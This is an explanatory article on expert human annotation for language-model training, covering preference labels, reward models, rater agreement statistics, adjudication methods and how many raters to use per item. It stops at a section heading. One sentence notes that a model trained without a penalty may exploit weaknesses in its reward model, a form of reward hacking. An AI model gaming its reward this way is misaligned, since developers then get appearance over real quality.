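# Expert annotation for language-model training: how many raters, how expert, and what defect labels cost

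## What does a rater's judgment become when a model is trained on it?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer requests well, and much of this later training relies on people's judgments of its answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method depends on judging being easier than writing, which *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, gives as one of the main intuitions for why such data work. Even judging is hard when the answer is a legal brief or an encyclopaedia entry, so developers start paying for professional skill.

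In this invented example, a developer asks a model for a short encyclopaedia paragraph about a footbridge and gets two drafts.

The Ostrey Bridge is a steel footbridge over the River Lenn. It opened in 1998 and cost £4.2 million, against a budget of £2.9 million. A 2003 report by the county auditor attributed the overrun to late changes in the foundations.

> Text B: The Ostrey Bridge is a steel footbridge over the River Lenn. It opened in 1998 at a cost of £4.2 million, a shameful waste of public money. Critics say the council ignored repeated warnings about the foundations.

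Text B has two faults that an encyclopaedia editor would remove. "A shameful waste of public money" is the writer's own opinion in a text that should be neutral (editorialising), and "Critics say" doesn't identify who made the claim (vague attribution). Text B is also the livelier of the two, so a hurried reader might well prefer it.

### From one choice to a reward

A rater reads a request and two drafts, A and B, and picks one. The developer stores the request, the chosen text and the rejected text as a preference label. Raters often supply more than a simple choice. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each answer to A or B before training.

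The label then goes to the reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Given the request and text A it produces a number r_A, and given the request and text B it produces r_B. Before training, these numbers mean nothing. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, ties them to the rater's choice:

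P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater prefers A, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two texts, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert derives the formula in three steps. He first gives each text a positive strength and makes A's chance of winning its share of the sum of the two strengths. He then writes each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number, which suits the output of a neural network. Finally, he divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A).

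Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices raters made. For each label, it reduces a loss of −log P, where P is the probability of the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model initially scores draft A at 0.2 and the livelier draft B at 0.7. The formula gives A a probability of 0.38, so a label for A has a loss of 0.97, and the update raises r_A and lowers r_B in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A label for B would have a loss of 0.47, and the update would move the scores the other way in proportion to 0.38. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change the model most, whether an expert caught a real problem or a tired rater made a mistake.

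After one pass through the data, the reward model can score texts that no rater has seen. Developers seldom make more passes, according to Lambert, because the reward model would start to memorise the pairs. The developer uses the reward model's scores to train the language model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of writing better, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It replaces each reward with a measure of how much more probable the trained model makes the text than the starting model does.

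Much of the rater's judgment has been lost by this point. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward is meaningful only when compared with another for the same request. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study, gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on a standard test. The chosen text need not be good, only better than the other one. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, such as the word "shameful". The reward model can learn to penalise editorialising only from many pairs in which the opinionated text lost, and if those texts also tended to be shorter, it may learn to reward length.

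### Four kinds of judgment

Developers can ask raters for several kinds of judgment, including comparisons. Here is what a rater might write about the bridge drafts for each of four kinds.

| Kind of judgment | Record for the bridge drafts |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better than B |
| Overall score | A: 4 out of 5. B: 3 out of 5 |
| Rubric score | Identifies the bridge (1 point): both. Gives year and cost (2): both. Contains no opinion (3): A only. Names the source of each criticism (2): A only. Totals: A 8, B 3 |
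| Defect label | A: none. B: "a shameful waste of public money", editorialising, major; "Critics say", vague attribution, minor |

Comparisons and overall scores capture much of the same information. Wang and colleagues had the same raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness, then say which answer was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. The strength of preference tracked the gap in helpfulness scores closely (a correlation of 0.90). But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer, so the comparison picks up differences too small for a five-point scale. Scores, however, give an absolute level, so a developer can discard every text below 3, which comparisons alone don't allow.

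In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on scores. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the known better of two answers higher, their best model trained on scores reached 93.0 and their best trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7. The comparison model counted a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. Ignoring the strength of preference made a larger difference, as the plain Bradley-Terry version scored 91.5. Requiring a wider gap in reward for strong preferences also gave 91.5. Meta used this older method for Llama 2 but, Lambert reports, dropped it for Llama 3.

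An overall score does not show which qualities of a text the rater weighed, but there is some evidence about them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers (people recruited online, without professional qualifications in the subject) rate model outputs from 1 to 5, and a different group answer yes or no to ten possible errors in the same outputs. A regression of the scores on the errors showed that refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. In a further experiment, texts that sounded more assertive tended to receive higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though the researchers could not tell which caused which. Text B has a very assertive tone, and a hurried reader could easily give it a high score for that tone without noticing the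 missing source.

Rubrics and defect labels both preserve the separate parts of a rater's judgment. A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance, often a new list for every request. One example reprinted in Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, for a request about museum artefacts, has ten criteria, five of them hard rules and five looser principles. Other rubrics give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for common mistakes. The weakness of rubrics is that a fault nobody anticipated does not lower the text's score. With defect labels, the rater instead works from the text, marking where each fault occurs, naming its type and saying how serious it is. Somebody must still decide how to combine the labels into an overall judgment. Text A has no faults and text B has two, so A ranks higher, but if A had the wrong opening year, somebody would have to decide how many vague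 attributions are as bad as one false date. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes feedback on marked stretches of text as a richer signal that is harder to collect, and says that developers do not use it much.

### Agreement, and how much of it is luck

If a second rater looks at the bridge drafts and prefers B, one of the two has slipped or they want different things from an encyclopaedia. Developers cannot tell which from one pair. They can have two raters judge many of the same pairs and count how often the answers match. The raw figure flatters the raters, because two people tossing coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

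kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs of texts, and each chooses the left-hand text 100 times. They both choose left on 75 pairs and both choose right on another 75, so they agree on 75% of the pairs. By chance they would both choose left on a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both choose right on another quarter, for 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

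In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, raters agreed with each other on 72% of two-way choices between summaries, which is a kappa of about 0.44 if the choices were balanced. Wang and colleagues used a version of kappa for graded answers, which treats "A much better" against "B much better" as a far larger disagreement than two slight preferences in opposite directions. They got 0.489 from the raw labels and 0.878 after dropping outlying labels and the pairs on which raters stayed split. Figures like the second measure agreement only on the data that was kept, so a buyer comparing datasets needs to know whether a supplier's figure was calculated before or after filtering.

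Chance agreement also depends on how common each answer is, which matters a lot for defect labels. If two raters each find editorialising in 10% of texts, they will agree by chance 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly on texts where neither marks anything. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

### One budget, four things to buy

Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. He gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract with a data supplier. With a fixed budget, a developer has to trade off the number of items, the number of raters per item, the raters' expertise and the detail of each judgment. At hypothetical prices of $2 for a crowdworker's comparison and $10 for an expert's, $12,000 buys one crowdworker's opinion on each of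 6,000 pairs, three crowdworkers' opinions on each of 2,000, or one expert's opinion on each of 1,200. If marking defects takes three times as long as picking a winner, the same money buys an expert's defect labels for 400 pairs.

A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula shows what expertise is supposed to add. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models that multiply the difference in reward by a number β for each rater:

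P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

A rater with β = 0 chooses between two texts at random. If text A's true score is 1 higher than text B's, a rater with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time and a rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Someone who pays for an expert is hoping for a higher β. But the survey points out that one fixed β per rater is too simple, because the same person can be reliable on some kinds of request and poor on others. A bridge engineer may catch a wrong load figure but miss a vague attribution such as "Critics say".

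How to split the money depends on what the labels are for. Some uses average over many labels, such as finding out which of two language models writes better entries. Suppose careful raters would prefer the first model's text in 60% of 1,000 pairs. If one label in five is reversed at random, the first model's share falls to about 56%, with a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so it still wins. Random errors narrow the gap without changing which model wins. But if most raters share a taste for assertive prose, more labels only make the wrong answer more certain. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias. The assertiveness result from Hosking and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about the claim of low bias, at least for crowdworkers.

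A reward model learns from each label individually. It has to score any text for any request, whereas a ranking of models needs only a handful of numbers, and it typically sees each pair only once. If one label in five is backwards, 200 of those 1,000 pairs train it to prefer the worse text. One response is to clean the data heavily, as Wang and colleagues did. They paid for three to five raters on nearly every pair, dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and also left out those whose average rating was zero, 22% of the samples. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that filtering its labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help. Wrong labels on different pairs partly cancel because all the pairs adjust the same network, and every discarded pair is also a lost example. The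 two projects differed in task, raters and models, so they do not settle how much to spend on cleaning.

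## How is a panel of expert raters organised?

Cleaning happens after the developer has paid for the labels, and much of their quality depends on earlier decisions about who rates, what instructions the raters get and what happens when two of them disagree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality in *Data Annotation as Measurement* and found the same broad sequence across disciplines: design the task, choose and train the raters, assess the labels, then improve them or settle on final ones. Because published papers seldom explain how a team made its choices, they also interviewed ten North American researchers who had worked on such projects, half of them in law. This group doesn't represent the commercial labelling industry, but it described difficulties that papers tend to leave out.

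### Who counts as an expert

A bridge engineer and an encyclopaedia editor would catch different faults in the footbridge article, so the team has to decide which faults matter before it can decide who is qualified.

The next step is to screen candidates, and Harvey and colleagues describe two common ways to do this: checking their record on earlier tasks and testing them before the work starts. A test needs an answer key, usually an expert's own labels for a small set of items. Interviewees warned that a key built from unrepresentative items will repeatedly miss important mistakes. For example, a test full of obviously loaded phrases like "a shameful waste of public money" won't show whether a candidate would notice a subtler one like "the long-overdue bridge".

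Seven of the ten interviewees said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly, although they saw experts as the gold standard.

Readers of published papers can rarely check what "expert" meant. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave some information about expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. When the researchers coded a smaller set of papers by hand, they agreed well on clearly stated facts such as pay but less well on expertise, because papers describe it loosely.

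### Instructions and practice rounds

Guidelines define a phrase like "encyclopaedic tone" so that two people can apply it in the same way. Longer guidelines cover more cases but are harder to read and use. Six of the ten interviewees also raised the difficulty of choosing how much text one label should cover. One team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt each other. The team widened the unit from a sentence to a whole exchange, expecting this to improve agreement, but could then no longer count how often a lawyer repeated an insinuation. Anyone marking editorialising faces the same choice when one sentence contains two opinions.

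Teams usually find such problems in a calibration round. Every rater labels the same small batch, then the team compares the results and rewrites the guidelines wherever raters read them differently. Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran such pilots, with long group discussions, for their hand-coded papers.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much instructions help raters while building reward models at the company Skywork AI. Their in-house raters, whom the researchers later joined, received separate guidance, drafted by language models, for each pair of answers. It covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, the qualities a user would want and how to choose between the answers. Raters had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult a model about which answer to choose but had to make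 the decision themselves. If a rater couldn't tell which answer was better, the team discarded the pair.

In the test, the same raters judged three batches of pairs under three sets of conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs that raters had judged from only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. With written guidance it reached 72.1, and with the full protocol, including the tools, 74.2. The batches differed by up to 0.6 points in the reward models they produced, so chance could explain the 0.4-point gain under the first condition and most of the 0.7-point difference between the first and second, but it can't easily explain the gain under the full protocol. Looking things up seems to have helped far more than written guidance did, though the pairs leaned towards questions with checkable answers, and a search can't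 settle matters of judgement such as whether "long-overdue" is an opinion.

The Skywork researchers also mention a cost: raters who follow preset criteria for each pair may leave minority preferences out of the data.

### Sharing out the items

The simplest plan is to give each item to two raters who work separately and bring in a third if they disagree. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this with a pool of twelve raters, ranging from master's students to professors.

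Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, built a test set for judging edited images. Two experts in generative AI compared five edited versions of a picture and discussed them until they agreed on a ranking, with ties allowed. A ranking with one image on top, two tied in the middle and two tied at the bottom gives eight pairs with a clear winner, and the two tied pairs are left out. The finished test set has 3,072 pairs.

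In *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), raters worked separately and a program resolved their conflicts. Each Chinese request had five answers and five raters, and each rater ranked three neighbouring answers. This gave 15 judgments on ten possible pairs, so most pairs got only one or two, too few for a vote to mean much. The program draws an arrow for each judgment from the better answer to the worse one. If the arrows form a loop (P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P), it merges those answers into a tie. It repeats this until no loops remain, then sorts the answers into a ranking. The final ranking never contradicts itself, but a single mistake by a rater can erase real differences between three answers. Across 2,492 requests, about 71% of the 24,920 possible pairs had a winner.

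In *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), legal raters wrote a rubric for each legal task. Fixed rules or a language model then scored the candidate answers, and the team chose pairs in which the better answer led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. One person checked each pair against the rubric, and the team kept only the pairs for which this check confirmed the automatic result.

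| Project | Raters | Judgments per item | Rule for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 12 researchers and students | At least two, independent | Discuss, then a third person decides |
| Luo and colleagues | Experts in generative AI | One joint ranking by two people | Discuss until they agree |
| Wen and colleagues | A different rater for each task | Five three-way rankings per request | Turn conflicting answers into ties |
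| Huang and colleagues | Legal raters write the rubrics | One automatic score, one human check | Drop the pair |

The legal design saves a lot of expert time, but it drops the pairs on which a person and the automatic scorer disagreed, which are the pairs where the person had something to add. Some of these disagreements will have been the person's mistakes, but in others the scorer will have missed a legal point that a good reward model should learn.

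### Checking the raters

The usual check is for a senior expert to relabel a sample of each rater's work and count the matches. This is reasonable if the items have right answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why it works badly for preferences. They model a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If a careful rater prefers text A with probability p, and the expert prefers it with probability q, their labels match with probability

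1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Suppose A is clearly better, so that p and q are both 0.95. A rater who is always careful matches the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs matches 82.4% of the time, so a modest sample would be enough to tell them apart. If the two texts are nearly equal and p and q are both 0.55, the figures are 50.5% and 50.4%, and no realistic number of checks would be enough.

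Real datasets contain both pairs in which one answer is clearly better and pairs that are close. On three of the four datasets the researchers examined, it took between 100 and 500 checks per rater to tell good raters from poor ones with reasonable confidence, even if the checker knew exactly how people's preferences divide. The fourth dataset, in which one answer was usually clearly better, needed far fewer. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a few hundred checks would be a large part of the work. Somebody would also have to check the experts doing the checking, and a company that could afford that many expert checks might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

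Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and see whether they repeat their answers. The chance of a repeat is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully instead of guessing, and δ is the share on which even a careful rater is in effect guessing the second time. With δ at 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95% of answers, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats 86%. These rates apply however close the texts are, but only if δ is the same for easy and hard pairs. It may not be, because a conscientious editor torn between two equally good drafts might well choose differently a week later. The check also can't detect a rater who always picks the longer text, since that person would repeat every answer.

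Still, asking raters to label some items twice costs little, and hardly anyone does it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that measured this kind of consistency, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive for computational linguistics. One of their interviewees said of the practice, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### Settling disagreements

A manager can tell from a low match rate that something is wrong, but not what. Harvey and colleagues separate five causes, all of which could arise with the footbridge drafts. A tired rater overlooks "Critics say" (error). The guidelines don't explain whether a quoted opinion counts as editorialising (ambiguity). The item doesn't show whether the bridge really cost £4.2 million (impossibility). Two raters disagree about how neutral the word "notable" is (subjectivity). A rater pastes in a language model's answer when the developer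 wanted a person's (identity).

Retraining the rater helps with the first of these but not with unclear guidelines, which need rewriting. Managers don't always distinguish the two. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters.

Even after making the guidelines as clear as it can, the team still has to combine several raters' labels into one. With three raters and two options, a majority vote always gives an answer, but it records 2–1 and 3–0 votes as the same label. If only one rater notices an error, such as a wrong opening year, the other two outvote her.

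Discussion lets a rater who has noticed an error point it out to the others. Luo and colleagues compared discussion with independent labelling and found that full agreement on one of their three criteria rose by 12.12%. That is weak evidence of better judgment, because people who talk until they agree will agree more often. They also found that rankings by a single pair of experts matched the majority of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time, which suggests that one pair can replace a larger panel. This may not hold for language-model output, because the experts shared a professional background and a flaw in a photograph is easier to point to than a missing source in a text. Discussion also loses the raters' initial opinions unless the team records them, and afterwards nobody can tell whether raters were persuaded by the better argument or deferred to the more senior person.

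A senior adjudicator needs less time if they review only the items on which the raters disagree. In the hand-coding by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the first two readings matched on 79.2% of entries, which left about a fifth to discuss and fewer for a third person to settle. But the adjudicator never sees items on which both raters made the same mistake, and the labels on the hardest items reflect one person's opinion.

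Organisers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the votes accordingly, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. In a simplified version, three invented raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, each judge the same 100 pairs of texts. It assumes that text A and text B are equally likely to be better. All three raters agree on 50 pairs. Ana is the odd one out on 10, Ben on 18 and Carla on 22.

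1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer. By that standard Ana is right on 90 pairs, Ben on 82 and Carla on 78.
2. Turn these into odds of being right: 9 for Ana (90 to 10), 4.6 for Ben and 3.5 for Carla. On the ten pairs where Ana stands alone, the odds are 9 for her answer against 4.6 × 3.5, or about 16, for the other one. Her answer therefore has a probability of 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36. Do the same for the other pairs.
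3. Work out everyone's accuracy again, using these probabilities as part marks. Ana now gets 0.36 of a mark for each of her ten lone answers, and Ben and Carla get 0.64. The new accuracies are 89%, 79% and 74%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

On the fourth pass, the method starts to rate Ana's lone answers as more likely right than wrong. The probability that they are right settles at 0.71, so the method overrules the majority on those ten pairs. Its accuracy estimates settle at about 94% for Ana, 75% for Ben and 70% for Carla. It gives Ana's answers more weight because she agrees with Ben on 72 pairs and with Carla on 68, while Ben and Carla agree on only 60. The simplest explanation is that Ana is usually right and the other two make separate mistakes.

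The method is unreliable when raters' mistakes aren't independent. If Ben and Carla both favour assertive prose, they will agree with each other more often, and the calculation will count that agreement as accuracy. The full version gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer. This suits defect labels, because a cautious rater may miss half the editorialising in a text but never mark any that isn't there. Both versions assume that a right answer exists, so when raters simply have different tastes, the one with unusual taste is treated as unreliable and loses influence. The method does give the team a probability for each item, which a vote doesn't provide.

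### One expert in charge

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, argues in *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), on his website hamel.dev, that most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" instead of a panel. For a tool that analyses legal documents, this could be a lawyer. Others can advise, but the expert sets the standard, so there are no conflicting labels to reconcile. If a company feels it needs five specialists to judge one exchange, Husain suspects that its product is too broad in scope. He makes an exception for larger organisations and for products that span several fields or cultures, though he thinks one expert is often enough even there.

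This advice is sensible for a company testing its own product, because the company is entitled to define a good answer as one its lawyer would accept. It is riskier for training data, because a reward model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's habits as well as their knowledge. Huang and colleagues had people judge a sample again without seeing each other's labels, and the two judgments matched 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. If one person had decided everything, choosing a different person would have changed perhaps one label in five or six, and nobody would have known which.

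It matters what raters disagree about. If they disagree about a rule, such as whether quoted opinions count as editorialising, one person can settle it and probably should, because having a firm rule matters more here than having the perfect one. But raters can't reliably catch their own oversights, and having a second person rate even a small share of the items would at least show how common those are.

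### Publishing the labels

Three interviewees in *Data Annotation as Measurement* believed some of their items had no single right answer, but they needed one label per item for the next step of their project. A team in that position can use the combined labels for its own work and still release the separate ones, with a code for each rater. Someone who receives only majority votes can't run the Dawid and Skene method or find out whether one rater caused most of the conflicts. The team should also report how many items it dropped and why, since dropping disputed pairs raises the agreement figures.

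Other researchers also need the guidelines to repeat the work, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers released them for only 34.1% of rating tasks. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model gave less detail about their methods than papers that used raters to build a dataset.

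## How many raters should judge each item?

Suppose each rater on a panel independently picks the better of two texts 75% of the time. If three of them vote, the majority is right when all three are right (0.75³ = 0.42) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42), for a total of 84%. Five raters reach 90% and seven reach 93%. Adding only a second rater does not improve accuracy, because the two either agree or tie, and breaking ties with a coin toss leaves accuracy at 75%.

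This arithmetic assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that raters make mistakes independently, neither of which is likely. In *Don't Label Twice*, a mathematical study of labelling budgets, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out that voting helps less when raters' accuracy varies from item to item. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority vote is now right only 78% of the time with three raters and 80% with five. Raters make few mistakes on the easy half for voting to correct, and on the hard half five raters do little better than one (59% against 55%).

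Shared mistakes do more damage. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors, where 0 means that one rater's error tells nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always err together. If one rater's score has an error variance of σ², the average of k raters' scores has an error variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. A panel of n independent raters would have σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

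effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.4 are equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent raters. Ten are equivalent to about 2.2, and no panel with the same correlation can exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5. The formula is exact for averages of scores but only a rough guide for votes.

| Raters | Majority right, all pairs equally hard | Majority right, half easy and half close | Effective number if ρ = 0.4 |
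|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 7 | 93% | 80% | 2.1 |

Lowering ρ can sometimes help more than hiring more raters, because extra raters of the same kind can't remove a bias they all share. If a more varied panel brought the correlation down from 0.4 to 0.2, five raters would be worth 2.8 independent raters, which is more than any number of raters could be worth at 0.4.

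### Another rater or another item?

A vote settles the label of one item. Often the developer doesn't care much about any single item and wants an average, such as the mean score of a model's encyclopaedia entries. With N items and k ratings of each, the variance of that average is

variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / N

The term σ_b² is the variance between items. It measures how much the entries really differ in quality, taking an entry's real quality to be the score it would get from averaging over all possible raters. The term σ_w² is the variance within an item, meaning how widely different raters' scores for the same entry spread. More raters shrink only σ_w², whereas more items shrink both, so new items have the advantage unless they are expensive. The cost is

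cost = N(c_item + k × c_rating)

Here c_rating is the price of one judgment and c_item is everything spent on an item before anybody judges it, such as writing the request and collecting the sources needed to check the answer. A fixed budget B therefore buys N = B/(c_item + k × c_rating) items. Putting this into the first formula and multiplying out gives

variance × B = σ_b²c_item + σ_w²c_rating + kσ_b²c_rating + σ_w²c_item/k

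The first two terms don't involve k. The third grows with k and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of raters:

k* = √((c_item/c_rating) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

Suppose raters differ a lot on a task, so that σ_w²/σ_b² = 2. If an item costs $4 and an expert's rating costs $16, k* is √(0.25 × 2) = 0.7, so the developer should use one rater. Using two would raise the variance by 20% on the same budget. For a legal task with the same ratio that needs a file of documents, an item might cost $30 and a rating $10. Then k* is √(3 × 2) = 2.4, so two or three raters are best. Being off by one or two raters seldom raises the variance much. In the legal example, two and three raters give exactly the same variance, one gives 20% more, and five give 12% more.

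You can estimate the ratio σ_w²/σ_b² with a small pilot in which two raters each score the same 50 or so items. Half the average squared difference between their scores estimates σ_w², and the variance of the items' average scores, minus σ_w²/2, estimates σ_b². For example, if the average squared difference is 2 and the variance of the averages is 1, then σ_w² is 1, σ_b² is 0.5 and the ratio is 2.

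The derivation assumes that a rater's deviation on each item is random and independent of their deviations on other items. A rater who is harsh on everything breaks that assumption, because the harshness doesn't average out over items. When comparing two models, the developer can reduce much of this effect by having the same person judge both models' answers to a request.

### What translation ratings show

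*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested these choices on real expert ratings. Professional translators judged the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems on 181 documents, with three translators for each document. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each error with a category and a severity, and fixed weights turn these marks into a score.

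The researchers then drew subsets of the ratings to imitate many smaller studies. When one simulated study found a statistically significant difference between systems, they counted how often a second put those systems in the same order. Studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than those with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

The agreement figures help explain this. Two translators' rankings of the systems on a single document had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Over all the documents both had judged, the correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85. Much of the disagreement cancels out over enough documents, without anyone having to settle it document by document.

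The experiment's design favoured single ratings because its budget counted only ratings and treated documents as free. When c_item is zero, the formula always gives the smallest possible number of raters. The simulations show that this holds for rankings as well as averages, and with real experts' rating habits rather than the independent errors the formula assumes. They don't show that one rating is best when each document costs $30 to prepare. Riley and colleagues also warn that their raters knew the task very well and that other tasks may have a different balance of noise. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a panel with a shared bias would repeat the same mistake.

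Developers can also make rankings more stable without collecting more ratings by changing how they assign the work. Giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings, compared with assigning translations at random.

### Comparing two models with right-or-wrong labels

Dorner and Hardt reach the same recommendation by proof. They consider how to identify the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that choose between two possible answers. The classifiers could be, for example, two reward models that each pick the better text in a pair. Raters label the correct answers, and each label is more likely to be right than wrong. They prove that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of as many items as possible gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. They also calculated exact probabilities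 for nearly five billion smaller cases and found the same result in all of them.

When comparing two models with a fixed number of labels, it is better to label more items once than fewer items three times. If each label is right with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the measured gap between the models by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.375 for q = 0.75 and never exceeds 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. Suppose one reward model is right on 80% of pairs and the other on 75%, with independent errors, and the developer has a budget for 1,500 labels. The developer would identify the better model about 95% of the time with single labels on 1,500 pairs, and about 90% of the time with three labels on each of 500 pairs.

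The proof assumes that raters' mistakes don't favour the worse model, but with preference data they might. In an invented example, two reward models disagree on 100 pairs. The better model is right on 60 and the worse on 40, but the worse model and the raters are both biased towards assertive prose. Raters label 65% of the 60 pairs correctly and 95% of the 40. With one label per pair, the worse model wins by 59 to 41. Voting helps because raters are still right more often than not, but the better model needs eleven raters per pair to come out ahead, by 51 to 49. If raters were right on fewer than half of the 60 pairs, adding raters would make the result worse.

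### The case for ten or more

Other researchers seem to recommend the opposite. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their article summarises *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a simulation based on five sets of crowd labels for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

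The simulation generates items on which raters disagree in much the same way as the real crowd did. Model A answers like the crowd, and model B does the same with some noise added. The researchers checked whether a study would detect that A was better, using budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 ratings per item.

The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure used to score the models. One measure compares a model's most common answer with the crowd's most common answer. At the smallest budget that worked, with a 30% share of noise in model B, the best number was one or two for four of the five sets of labels. This agrees with Dorner and Hardt, and on this measure three to five raters are too many. Another measure, total variation, compares the full split of opinion, so a model is wrong to answer "toxic" every time if only 60% of people would. On this measure, the best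 number ranged from 40 to 240.

So the two camps mostly disagree about what they want to measure. A single label is a noisy but usable estimate of the majority's opinion. It gives almost no information about how raters would split, because one rater can only produce a split of 100% to 0%.

The very large numbers of ratings per item still deserve some suspicion, because they leave so few items. A study with 500 ratings in total and 80 per item has six items, and one with 1,000 ratings and 120 per item has eight. That can be enough in the simulation because model B has the same share of noise on every item. But a real model may write well about bridges and badly about living people, and eight requests are too few to show that reliably. The paper's confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with between one and eight ratings per item, on all five sets of labels. Pandita and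 colleagues say that they couldn't afford to collect new ratings to check their results.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports that for many common measures even five to ten responses per item are not enough. That count applies to the models as well as the human raters, so the extra responses partly serve to measure how much a model varies from one answer to the next.

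A developer who does want the split of opinion on each item needs a large panel. If 60% of experts would prefer text A, a panel of five will still be unanimous 9% of the time. If 80% would prefer it, the panel will split three to two 26% of the time, so five votes are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. Twenty experts at $10 per judgment would give a better estimate, but $12,000 would then cover only 60 pairs. Measuring the average level of disagreement over a whole collection is much cheaper, since two ratings on each of many items are enough to calculate a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

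### Labels for training

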